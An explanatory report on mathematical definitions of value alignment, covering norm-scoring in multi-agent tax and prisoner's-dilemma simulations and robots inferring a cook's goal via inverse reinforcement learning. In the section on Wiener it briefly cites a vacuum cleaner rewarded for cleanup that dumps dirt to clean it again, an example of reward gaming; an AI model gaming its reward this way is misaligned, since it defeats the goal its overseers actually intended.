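# Formal definitions of value alignment: scoring norms in multi-agent systems and teaching goals to robots

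## Two problems called value alignment, and the tools for stating them

In artificial intelligence, value alignment is the problem of making systems act according to what people value. Researchers in multi-agent systems and in human-robot interaction have each defined it mathematically. Both groups write of "the value alignment problem", but they started from quite different practical questions.

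A multi-agent system is a collection of people or programs ("agents") that share an environment and affect one another. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) simulates a society of 200 agents who pay tax into a common fund and receive money back from it. A few try to evade the tax. The problem is to choose the tax rates, the share that each wealth group gets back, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine so that the society becomes more equal. In this tradition, alignment is a score given to a set of rules based on the results they produce.

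The other question is how a robot can work out a person's goal from her actions, early enough to help. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a person who cooks with the help of a robot arm. She has a meal in mind, say soup or salad, and cannot or will not tell the robot which. In this tradition, alignment is a game in which only the human knows the goal.

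The kitchen is small enough to introduce nearly all the mathematics that both traditions need.

### States, actions and rewards

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the kitchen of Fisac and colleagues, the spinach is absent or chopped, the tomatoes are absent, chopped or puréed, and the bread is absent, sliced or toasted, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 states. An action, such as chopping the tomatoes, moves the kitchen from one state to another. A transition is the triple of old state, action and new state. A set of states, a set of actions and a set of transitions form a labelled transition system, in which each transition is labelled with the name of its action. A path is a chain of transitions.

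The same description fits a whole society if "action" means everything that all the agents do at that step. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) gives payday as an example. A person has x in the bank, the action "salary received" occurs, and the next state has x plus the salary. Under a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a state with x plus 0.8 times the salary. In this account, a rule changes which actions are possible or where they lead.

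A Markov decision process (MDP) adds probabilities and rewards to a labelled transition system, which lists only what can happen. For each state and action, an MDP specifies the probability of each possible next state and a reward, a number that measures how good it is to take that action in that state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. In the kitchen, let the reward be 1 when the team finishes the meal she wants and 0 at every other step.

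A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare two policies one adds up the rewards that each collects, and usually counts later rewards for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

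Because chance plays a part, the quantity to maximise is the expected sum, the average over everything that might happen. Researchers call this the value of a policy, and they write Q(s, a) for the expected sum that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. (This technical sense of "value" is separate from the one in "value alignment", which is unfortunate but by now beyond repair.)

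### A goal the robot cannot see

The robot does not know the reward. Soup requires puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad requires chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The reward parameter, θ, is the hidden quantity that fixes what the human wants. Here θ is either "soup" or "salad".

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. With two recipes, the kitchen has 36 states, because each of the 18 arrangements of food can occur with either of two intentions. The robot sees the arrangement but not the intention, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Here the belief is a single number, the probability that she wants soup.

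Bayes' rule says how the belief should change. Take each hypothesis, multiply its old probability by the probability it gave to what just happened, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts at 0.5 for soup, the counter is empty, and she is about to chop either the spinach or the tomatoes. A salad needs both, so if she wants salad she picks each with probability 0.5. Spinach ruins a soup, so if she wants soup she picks the tomatoes with probability 0.9, the remaining 0.1 allowing for a slip. She chops the tomatoes. The new probability of soup is

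(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64.

If she had chopped the spinach, it would have been 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17. Chopping tomatoes is weak evidence, much weaker than chopping spinach, because both meals begin with tomatoes.

If the robot puts the probability of soup at 0.64, puréeing the tomatoes has a 36% chance of being a mistake, because it would spoil a salad. Slicing the bread is useful for both recipes, and meanwhile she may do something that reveals more about which one she wants. A solution to a POMDP is a policy that maps beliefs, as well as visible states, to actions, and it takes into account the value of leaving room to learn. But computing the exact solution is, in Murphy's words, "wildly intractable" in general, which helps to explain why the worked examples in this literature are so small.

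### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The numbers 0.9 and 0.5 in that update are arbitrary, but they stand for a theory of how a person with a given goal behaves. A robot needs such a theory to learn goals by watching people.

Reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares IRL with its counterpart in economics, Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for building capable artificial agents. An agent could copy the behaviour directly, but a reward function is often a far more compact description of it. For example, "she wants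 soup" applies in every state of the kitchen, including those in which nobody has watched her cook.

The task has no unique answer, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who chops tomatoes first may be making soup or salad, or may simply enjoy chopping tomatoes. They may even be indifferent to everything, since every action is optimal when all outcomes have the same reward. Early methods chose the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin.

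The other problem is the assumption that the person acts optimally. If the robot assumes she never errs, it gives zero probability to her chopping spinach when she wants soup. If she then chops spinach by mistake, the robot rules out soup, and no later evidence can change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the old probability, which is now zero. The field soon moved to a noisy model of human behaviour. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea of recovering an objective from optimal behaviour to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control, and describes how several research groups, with different motives, then converged on what is now the usual model of a fallible human.

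That model is Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ open to her. The number β sets how sharply she favours better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she approaches perfect choice. Fisac and colleagues present the formula as a common case of the Luce choice rule, a model from psychology and econometrics in which people choose better options more often, though not always.

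We can apply it to the kitchen by giving an action the value 1 if the meal is still possible afterwards and 0 if it is not. A cook who wants salad is then equally likely to choose tomatoes or spinach at every β. For a cook who wants soup, the chance of choosing tomatoes is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), and the 0.9 above corresponds to a β of about 2.2. The robot starts from a belief of 0.5 in each row.

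| β that the robot assumes | Chance that a cook who wants soup picks tomatoes | Belief in soup after she chops tomatoes | Belief in soup after she chops spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The last column shows why β matters. A robot that assumes β = 5 treats one handful of spinach as near proof that her goal is salad. If she is actually a distracted cook with a β of 1, the robot is far too confident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports, at larger scale, that overestimating β does particular harm to the inferred reward and that estimating β along with the reward avoids much of this harm.

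*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists some reasons for using the Boltzmann formula to model human choice. The formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least beyond certain facts about observed behaviour, and it can be derived by supposing that finding the best option takes effort. The paper also warns that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, and that inferring people's values accurately will require richer ones. Boltzmann errors are random, and less harmful mistakes are more likely, whereas many human errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) tests the case of a person who looks only a short way ahead. A robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality drew bad inferences from her behaviour, while one that modelled her as short-sighted often did much better, even when it had the degree of short-sightedness wrong. Still, *Partial Identifiability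 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that most IRL algorithms assume perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality or a close relative of it, so the formula appears constantly in the rest of this report.

### Where each tradition found its idea of value

The robot researchers trace their problem to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that before people start a machine that acts too fast for them to intervene, they should make certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a mere imitation of it. Most of his examples are stories about magic that follows instructions literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom keeps fetching water until he nearly drowns. One is about a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner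 goes bankrupt because he can't sell the bottles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with Wiener's warning and adds the example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

All of these are failures to state an objective, and the language for objectives came from economics. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a sensible gambler maximises average utility, the worth of an outcome to that person, rather than average money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea an axiomatic basis in 1944. The reward function of an MDP assigns utility step by step. "Value" in the robot tradition therefore means whatever the human's reward function encodes, whether that is a taste for soup or a moral conviction.

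Multi-agent researchers drew on social psychology instead. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values identifies ten broad values, from power and achievement to benevolence and universalism. Schwartz (2022) considers them likely to be universal because they help people with three requirements of existence: their needs as organisms, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Montes and Sierra make little use of the list, but they adopt four features that Schwartz ascribes to values: values are beliefs or concepts, transcend particular situations, refer to desirable goals, and serve as standards for judging. A value is thus too abstract to compute with until somebody says what it means in a given setting. Equality may mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and splitting the chores evenly at home. Montes and Sierra call such a concrete goal the grounding of the value,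 and they let the system's designer choose it.

They and Sierra and colleagues also add a consequentialist reading, in which what matters about a value is the outcomes it favours. If equality is a standard for ranking states of the world, one can test whether a rule serves equality by looking at the states it leads to. Montes and Sierra contrast this with earlier work that took the link between norms and values as an input and did not check it against results. Sierra and colleagues concede that the consequentialist reading eventually commits them to measuring different values on a common scale. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that lying is wrong whatever its consequences, unless the description of the state records lies.

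The rules are called norms, a word with two meanings in this field. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population without anyone decreeing it, like queueing. A prescriptive norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that a central authority lays down, like a tax. Only prescriptive norms matter here, because a designer can choose them. Often a designer can choose little else. The operator of an online marketplace, for example, sets the rules of trade but does not write the programs that trade there and cannot inspect their reasoning.

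Agents may be able to break a prescriptive norm and risk a penalty. If the system instead makes the forbidden action impossible, the norm is "regimented". Montes and Sierra admit that regimented norms are unlike most rules in real life. Software platforms can often use them, however, by blocking forbidden transactions.

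## Alignment as a score that norms earn

Sierra and colleagues presented the short definition behind the multi-agent tradition in 2019 at a workshop on responsible AI agents and posted the text two years later. They reason that norms determine how a system behaves, so whether the system is aligned with a value depends on whether its norms are.

The definition rests on four assumptions. The first is that values are mental constructs that play a part in an agent's rational behaviour. The second is that values are understood in consequentialist terms. The third is that a society adopts norms to encourage some behaviour and discourage the rest, and that norms work through incentives. The fourth is that the setting is an online system that people and programs share under explicit rules. At each moment the system has a single state, the same for everyone, and only permitted events and rule-abiding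 actions can change it, so the definition doesn't need to account for cheating.

### The definition

A value is represented mathematically as a preference between states. For a value v, the function Prf_v(s, s′) gives a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much an agent who holds v prefers state s′ to state s on the basis of that value. The number is positive if she prefers s′, negative if she prefers s, and 0 if she is indifferent. For example, someone who values equality between women and men prefers equal pay to women earning less, so her Prf_v(s, s′) is positive when pay is unequal in s and equal in s′.

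Alignment is defined relative to an agent. Two people who both care about equality can have different preference functions, so the same tax may be aligned for one and misaligned for the other. Merging their preferences into a single function requires choosing a method, and Sierra and colleagues offer the plain average as the simplest candidate.

Applying a norm to a world produces a "normative world", with the same actions but altered transitions and perhaps new states. The 20% income tax, for example, changed the state that payday leads to. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) restates the definition more narrowly, so that norms only remove transitions from the original world. A tax fits that version only if the original world already contained the taxed outcomes.

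The degree of alignment of a norm n with a value v is the average preference over every transition of every path in the normative world:

Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σ_d Prf_v(state before step d, state after step d) / Σₚ length(p)

Here p runs over the paths and d over the steps of each path. Every Prf lies between −1 and 1, so the average does too. A positive result counts as alignment and a negative one as misalignment.

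Listing every path is seldom practical. Two players with two moves each can play ten rounds in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and some worlds have infinitely many states. Sierra and colleagues therefore propose Monte Carlo sampling. They draw x random paths of length l, add up the preferences along them and divide the total by x·l. They define the relative alignment of two norms as the first norm's score minus the second's, so a positive result means that the first norm is better aligned.

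### Four readings of "equality"

Their test case is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gets nothing. Each player gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both gain more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The state is the pair (x, y), where x and y are the total gains of A and B so far.

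The norms are three tax rules. Nobody receives the revenue, which simply leaves the game.

| Gain in the round | Kept with no tax | Kept under the incremental tax | Kept under the one-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

Sierra and colleagues then define four preference functions that A might hold for equality. The descriptions are theirs, with short names added here.

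- Pure equality, in which A prefers states with higher equality: |x − y| / max{x, y} − |x′ − y′| / max{x′, y′}
- Shared gain, in which A prefers higher equality only if A's own gain is not lower: (1 − |y′ − x′| / max{x′, y′}) · (x′ − x) / max{x′, x}
- Relative gain, in which A prefers higher personal gain only if equality is not lower: (x′ − x) / (2·max{x′, x}) − (y′ − y) / (2·max{y′, y})
- Own gain, in which A prefers higher personal gain regardless of equality: (x′ − x) / max{x′, x}

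The fraction |x − y| / max{x, y} measures inequality. It is 0 when the players have the same amount and 1 when one of them has everything. Suppose both players have 6, there is no tax, and they play one more round.

| Next state | Pure equality | Shared gain | Relative gain | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 12), both cooperate | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (9, 9), both defect | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
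| (15, 6), only A defects | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| (6, 15), only B defects | −0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |

The relative-gain column does not match its description. A scores 0.30 for pulling ahead of B, which ends perfect equality, and 0 when both players double their money. The formula describes someone who wants their wealth to grow faster than their neighbours', which is close to the opposite of a moderate egalitarian. The shared-gain and own-gain columns have no negative entries because wealth never falls in this game. Under those two measures no norm can count as misaligned, so only comparisons between norms are informative.

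Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds for each combination of norm, preference function and behaviour. They set strategy aside and let the players choose at random from the available moves. In the table, ">" means better aligned and "=" means a tie.

| Behaviour | Pure equality | Shared gain | Relative gain | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates, B random | incremental > none = one-third | all tie | all tie | none > one-third > incremental |
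| A defects, B random | incremental > none = one-third | all tie | all tie | none = incremental, with the sign before one-third misprinted |
| A random, B cooperates | incremental > none = one-third | all tie | all tie | all tie |
| A random, B defects | incremental > none = one-third | incremental > none = one-third | incremental > none = one-third | none = incremental > one-third |
| Both random | all tie | all tie | all tie | all tie |

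A strong supporter of equality ranks the incremental tax first whenever one player's behaviour is fixed. Under the moderate readings of equality, no tax is usually preferred, except when B always defects and so tends to be richer. An A who cooperates and cares only about personal gain ranks the incremental tax last. The taxes are the same in every column, so the ranking depends on what A means by equality.

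Several of these rankings are hard to reproduce, because Sierra and colleagues publish them without the underlying scores and do not state how much money the players start with. In Montes and Sierra's version of the game, both start with nothing. Starting from (0, 0) reproduces the first four rows of the pure-equality column but not the last, where the published ranking is a tie. Sierra and colleagues explain that tie by saying that two random players produce an egalitarian society, so no norm can improve on it. But the players are equal only on average. In most single games one of them gets ahead, and after two rounds the expected inequality is 0.4625 with no tax and about 0.411 with the incremental tax. In the top row, the published own-gain ranking puts the three rules in order, but they should tie if A cooperates and starts from nothing, because each tax then only multiplies every gain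 by a constant and the fractions do not change. The published order appears if A starts with some money, but if both players start with the same positive amount, no tax and the one-third tax no longer tie exactly under pure equality. Sierra and colleagues may have counted near-ties as ties.

### Two rounds by hand

A two-round game shows where the incremental tax's advantage comes from. A always cooperates, B chooses at random, and the players start from (0, 0). The inequality fraction is 0/0 at the start, so we set it to zero because both players have the same amount.

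| B's two moves | Chance | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates twice | 1/4 | (12, 12), inequality 0 | (6, 6), inequality 0 | (8, 8), inequality 0 |
| Cooperates once | 1/2 | (6, 15), inequality 0.6 | (3, 7), inequality 0.571 | (4, 10), inequality 0.6 |
| Defects twice | 1/4 | (0, 18), inequality 1 | (0, 8), inequality 1 | (0, 12), inequality 1 |
| Expected final inequality | | 0.55 | 0.536 | 0.55 |
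| Degree of alignment | | −0.275 | −0.268 | −0.275 |

Each alignment score is the starting inequality minus the expected final inequality, divided by the number of rounds (two). With no tax, the score is (0 − 0.55) / 2 = −0.275.

The whole difference comes from the middle row. The incremental tax reduces B's gain from defecting, relative to what both gain by cooperating, from 9 versus 6 to 4 versus 3. If B always does the same thing, the tax does not change the inequality.

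Under pure equality, the one-third tax scores exactly the same as no tax, because the score depends only on the ratio between the two fortunes, and cutting both by a third leaves that ratio unchanged. A rule that cut everyone's fortune by 99% would also score as well as no rule.

All three scores are negative. The game starts from perfect equality, which no norm can improve, so even the best-ranked tax counts as misaligned with equality.

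Over ten rounds the gap is smaller but remains. With A fixed, B has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of moves, so the scores can be calculated exactly. They are −0.0590 with no tax and −0.0564 with the incremental tax. A sample of 20,000 games has a standard error of roughly 0.0001, so the original experiment's sample was more than large enough to distinguish the two scores.

### When only the first and last states count

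The calculation used only the starting state and the final states, although the definition averages over every step. The shortcut works because pure equality is a difference between the grades of two states. Let g(s) be any grade of a state, in this case minus its inequality, and suppose that Prf(s, s′) = g(s′) − g(s). Along a path of l steps the preferences add up to

(g(s₁) − g(s₀)) + (g(s₂) − g(s₁)) + … + (g(s_l) − g(s_{l−1})) = g(s_l) − g(s₀).

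Every intermediate grade appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For paths of equal length from a common start, the definition becomes

Algn(n, v) = (E[g(s_l)] − g(s₀)) / l,

where E is the average over paths.

When two norms start from the same state and run for the same number of steps, the term g(s₀) cancels from their relative alignment, and the norm that leads to the better final state on average scores higher. For this family of preferences, averaging over transitions therefore ranks norms exactly as grading only the final state would. Montes and Sierra later graded norms by the final state alone in their work on taxes.

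Dividing by l also makes scores from different time spans incomparable, even though the scale nominally runs from −1 to 1. Inequality lies between 0 and 1, so a pure-equality score must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 over ten rounds, and between −0.01 and 0.01 over a hundred. A tax that does the same total damage to equality therefore scores ten times closer to zero over a hundred rounds than over ten.

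Own gain does not telescope, so the order of the rounds affects the total, and a small gain followed by a large one scores higher than the reverse. Suppose that with no tax both players defect in the first round and only A defects in the second. The state goes from (0, 0) to (3, 3) to (12, 3), and A's preferences add up to 3/3 + 9/12 = 1.75. If the rounds are reversed, the state goes from (0, 0) to (9, 0) to (12, 3), and the sum is 9/9 + 3/12 = 1.25. Pure equality gives −0.75 in both cases.

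This sensitivity to order can be a merit, since people care how they got somewhere. But it also creates a loophole, which doesn't appear in the prisoner's dilemma because wealth there never falls. If A's wealth rises from 10 to 15, then to 20, and then drops back to 10, the own-gain preferences are 5/15, 5/20 and −10/20, which add up to about +0.08. A society that repeated this cycle forever would earn a positive score without A ending up any richer. This is the same problem as in the vacuum cleaner example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A telescoping preference avoids it, because the sum is zero over any path that ends where it began.

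### Change and level

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the definition for AI systems and applies it to a self-driving car whose state is Safe, Unsafe or Accident. The two norms are "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe". For the value of safety, the move from Safe to Unsafe has a preference of −0.2, and the move from Unsafe to Accident has a preference of −0.4.

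Under the slow norm the car stays in the Safe state at every step, so the degree of alignment is 0. Under the fast norm it can go from Safe to Unsafe to Accident, and Barez and Torr put the average over four possible paths at about −0.22. They rightly conclude that the slow norm is better aligned with safety.

A norm that keeps the car safe forever is about as good as a safety norm can be, yet it scores 0, the score the definition gives to indifference. A wrecked car that stays wrecked also scores 0, since a step from Accident to Accident changes nothing. If the preference for returning to Safe is as strong as the preference against leaving it, a car that drifts into danger and recovers scores 0 as well. The definition measures change, but most people who ask whether a system is aligned with safety want to know how safe it is.

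This does little harm when ranking norms from a common starting point, because the slow norm still scores higher than the fast one and the incremental tax still scores higher than no tax. It does harm when someone treats the sign of the score as a verdict, or compares norms in two societies that start from different places. In such a comparison, a harsh regime that goes from terrible to bad would outscore a decent one that stays decent.

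The definition itself allows an easy repair, since Prf may be any function of the two states, including one that ignores the earlier state. Montes and Sierra made this change when they returned to the prisoner's dilemma. Their new equality preference is

Prf(s, s′) = 1 − 2·|x′ − y′| / (x′ + y′),

which is 1 whenever the players have equal wealth after the round and −1 whenever one of them has everything. Their reason was that the game starts from "a very peculiar position of perfect equality", so that tracking the disparity as it arises is more helpful than comparing consecutive states. They add that a preference function need not have this form.

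In the two-round game above, the new function gives about 0.036 for no tax and for the one-third tax, and 0.05 for the incremental tax. The ranking is the same as before, but every value is now positive instead of negative. Two players who cooperate throughout now score 1 instead of 0. However, Prf now effectively grades one state rather than expressing a preference between two, and the degree of alignment is the average grade of the states that a society visits.

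Sierra and colleagues call their formula "an initial proposal" and suggest other ways to treat time. The formula could consider the variance of the preferences, since some people would favour steady improvement over ups and downs. It could also give more weight to some states, such as those in the distant future, which might matter more. Montes and Sierra mention the opposite, a discount that gives later transitions less weight. Neither paper develops these ideas.

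With telescoping preferences, it matters whether later steps count more or less than earlier ones. Suppose two paths lead from (0, 0) to (6, 15) with no tax. On the first, both players cooperate and then B defects, so inequality goes from 0 to 0 to 0.6. On the second, B defects and then both cooperate, so it goes from 0 to 1 to 0.6. With equal weights, both paths have a sum of −0.6. If the second step counts double, the first path gets 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 and the second gets −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The path with the equal middle state scores lower because its rise in inequality comes in the step that counts double. If the second step counts half, the sums are −0.3 and −0.8, so the path with early equality scores higher. Anyone who wants to favour the distant future should therefore weight the grades of states rather than the changes between them.

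In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) write that researchers still lack metrics for the degree to which norms promote or demote values, and for how misalignment develops over time. They call for indices of oscillation, trend and stability. The first complaint seems too strong, since the degree of alignment is such a metric. The second is fair, because an average can be the same for a stable society and one that swings between extremes.

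### Paths of equal weight

The definition counts every path once, however likely it is. Barez and Torr list transition probabilities for their car, such as 0.8 for ending up Unsafe after driving fast from Safe and 0.6 for an accident after driving fast from Unsafe. A car that keeps driving fast therefore has a 0.48 probability of going from Safe through Unsafe to Accident. Their formula doesn't use these probabilities, so the fast norm would still score about −0.22 if accidents were a hundred times rarer.

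Barez and Torr's formula also differs slightly from the original, because it averages the preferences within each path and then averages over the paths, whereas the original pools all the transitions. The results agree when every path has the same length, but otherwise short paths have more influence under Barez and Torr's method. For example, if one path has a single step with a preference of −1 and another has nine steps with a preference of 0, pooling gives −1/10 = −0.1, while averaging within paths first gives (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. If accidents end journeys early, averaging within paths first therefore gives them more weight.

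Using equal weights in the prisoner's dilemma amounts to assuming that players choose by tossing a coin. If B instead defects only one time in five, the pure-equality score in the two-round game becomes −0.116 with no tax and −0.111 with the incremental tax. The order is unchanged, but the scores are less than half as negative as under the coin-toss assumption.

A deeper problem comes from the third assumption. Norms are supposed to work through incentives. The definition counts how a fine changes the state that follows an offence, but not that people offend less often because of the fine, which is usually the reason for having one.

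The tax example has this problem. A selfish player still does better by defecting under all three rules. Against a cooperator, defecting pays 4 rather than 3 under the incremental tax and 6 rather than 4 under the one-third tax. Against a defector, it pays 3 rather than 0 and 2 rather than 0. Two selfish players starting from (0, 0) would therefore defect in every round whatever the tax, their wealth would stay equal, and each norm would score exactly 0 for pure equality. The incremental tax has an advantage only because the simulated players ignore it. It also removes the reason to cooperate, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pay 3 under this tax.

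Sierra and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They assume for simplicity that all transitions are equally probable, but write that in reality norms make some states easier to reach and agents do not choose at random. They would give unlikely paths less weight where the probabilities are known, and they leave the effect of the assumption to future work. Barez and Torr make the same assumption and suggest the same extension. The change to the formula is simple, since an expected value replaces the plain average over paths. Finding the probabilities is harder, because it requires a model of how people will respond to a rule that does not exist yet.

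Montes and Sierra let the agents, rather than the designer, choose the players' strategies. They call a set of strategies an alignment equilibrium if no agent can increase alignment with its own value by changing only its own strategy. Using 10,000 sampled games of ten rounds, they found that a player who values equality does best by cooperating exactly as often as the other player. Two players who always defect therefore get the maximum score for equality, as do two who always cooperate, although the defectors each earn half as much. When one player values gain, the other values equality, and each cooperates with a fixed probability, the only equilibrium they found is for both to always defect.

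These games had no taxes, and Montes and Sierra left open how norms would change the equilibria. Still, the result shows that a score can depend heavily on behaviour. With the payoffs held fixed, alignment with equality ranges from its maximum to very low values as the players change how often they cooperate.

### Where the preferences come from

The definition turns preferences between states into a score for norms, and somebody has to supply the preferences. Sierra and colleagues go some way towards explaining how. They associate each value v with a set of relevant properties, Φ_v. For equality between women and men, these might include equal salaries and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. The preference between two states should then depend only on how far each state satisfies those properties:

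Prf_v(s, s′) = f(P(s ⊨ Φ_v), P(s′ ⊨ Φ_v)),

where P(s ⊨ Φ_v) is the degree to which state s satisfies Φ_v. They leave both P and f to future work.

This omission is serious, because the choice among four formulas for equality decided which tax came first, and one of the formulas did not match its own description. Calculating alignment could not have caught that mistake, since the definition accepts any function with values between −1 and 1. Someone who favors a particular norm can probably find a defensible-sounding Prf under which it ranks first. But they must write the function down, so others can check it against examples like the round from (6, 6) above. That is useful for a public decision about taxes, even if the score itself settles little.

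Even a modest value needs a carefully written function. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) considers sharing water fairly among four villages of different sizes. It grades each state by one minus the Gini index (a standard measure of inequality) of the water available to each person. It weights each village by population, so a village of 25 people counts 25 times. Counting each village once would be just as easy to compute but would describe a different idea of fairness.

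Other researchers try to learn the preferences from people. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call computational representations of values "notoriously difficult to engineer". Their method starts from a list of value names, which a person must still write, and treats each value as a separate component of the reward in an MDP. It then infers from human demonstrations and comparisons what each value means in that setting and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested the method on two simulated problems, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network. The method brings inverse reinforcement learning into the multi-agent tradition, with the difference that the learned rewards keep the names of the values they represent.

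*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also differs in defining alignment with a value as an ordering of whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from start to finish, whereas Prf compares two neighbouring states. An ordering of trajectories can rank a history in which nobody ever went hungry above one with a famine in the middle, even if both start in the same state, end in the same state and take equally long. An average of the changes in a state's grade would treat those two histories as equal.

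## Searching for the norms that score best

Once every set of norms has a score, a computer can search for the set with the highest one. Montes and Sierra based a design method on this, using the degree of alignment as the score. The designer describes the society, writes norms with adjustable numbers and a formula for each value, and runs an optimiser to search for the numbers that score best.

They first simplified the score, so that it grades only the state in which the society ends up. A semantics function f_v gives each state a grade from −1, if it strongly opposes the value v, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. The degree of alignment of a normative system N is the expected grade of the final state:

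Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)]

They estimate it by simulating 500 paths of ten steps each and averaging the grades of the final states. They mention that a designer could instead average the grades of all the states along a path, or take the lowest grade. This choice would matter to anyone affected by the intermediate states.

### A society with twelve adjustable numbers

Their test case is the tax society from the start of this report. Each of its 200 agents starts with a random amount of money between 0 and 100. At every step the model ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten agents are evaders, who always try to skip their taxes, and the other 190 always pay. The taxes go into a common fund, which grows by 5%, and the government then pays all of it back to the agents, evaders included. Four norms govern this cycle:

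- Tax: a rate for each wealth group, from 0 to 100% of current wealth.
- Redistribution: a share of the fund for each group, which its members split equally. The five shares add up to 100%.
- Detection: the probability of catching an evader at each step. It cannot exceed 50%, to imitate the difficulty of the job.
- Fine: an extra fraction, from 0 to 100%, that a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax, up to everything the evader owns.

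That makes twelve numbers, and a normative system fixes them all.

The two values are equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2·GI, where GI is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has everything. Fairness means that evaders should suffer for evading, and is scored as 2·P − 1, where P is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group. Wealth distributed uniformly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of 1/3, so equality should start at about 0.33. About a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest fifth, so fairness should start at about −0.6. The simulated starting scores are 0.34 and −0.59.

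Montes and Sierra search for norms that promote both values by multiplying the two grades. When both grades are negative, they make the product negative so that two failures do not count as a success. The product of two positive fractions is smaller than either one, so a society that scores 0.8 on each value gets only 0.64 for the pair.

The optimiser is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. It keeps 100 candidate normative systems. To choose a parent, it draws two candidates at random and takes the one with the higher alignment. It produces new candidates by blending the parameter values of two parents, and it copies the five best candidates of each generation unchanged into the next. The search ends when a candidate scores above 0.9, when 50 generations pass without improvement, or after 500 generations. This kind of search suits the problem because the score comes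 from a simulation, so there is no formula to differentiate.

### What the winning rules do

The percentages for taxes and shares run from the poorest group to the richest.

| | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Shares of the fund | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
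| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Degree of alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The search stops once a score exceeds 0.9, so 0.95 and 0.93 may not be the highest possible scores. The 0.66 is also better than it looks, because it corresponds to about 0.81 on each value if the two scores are equal.

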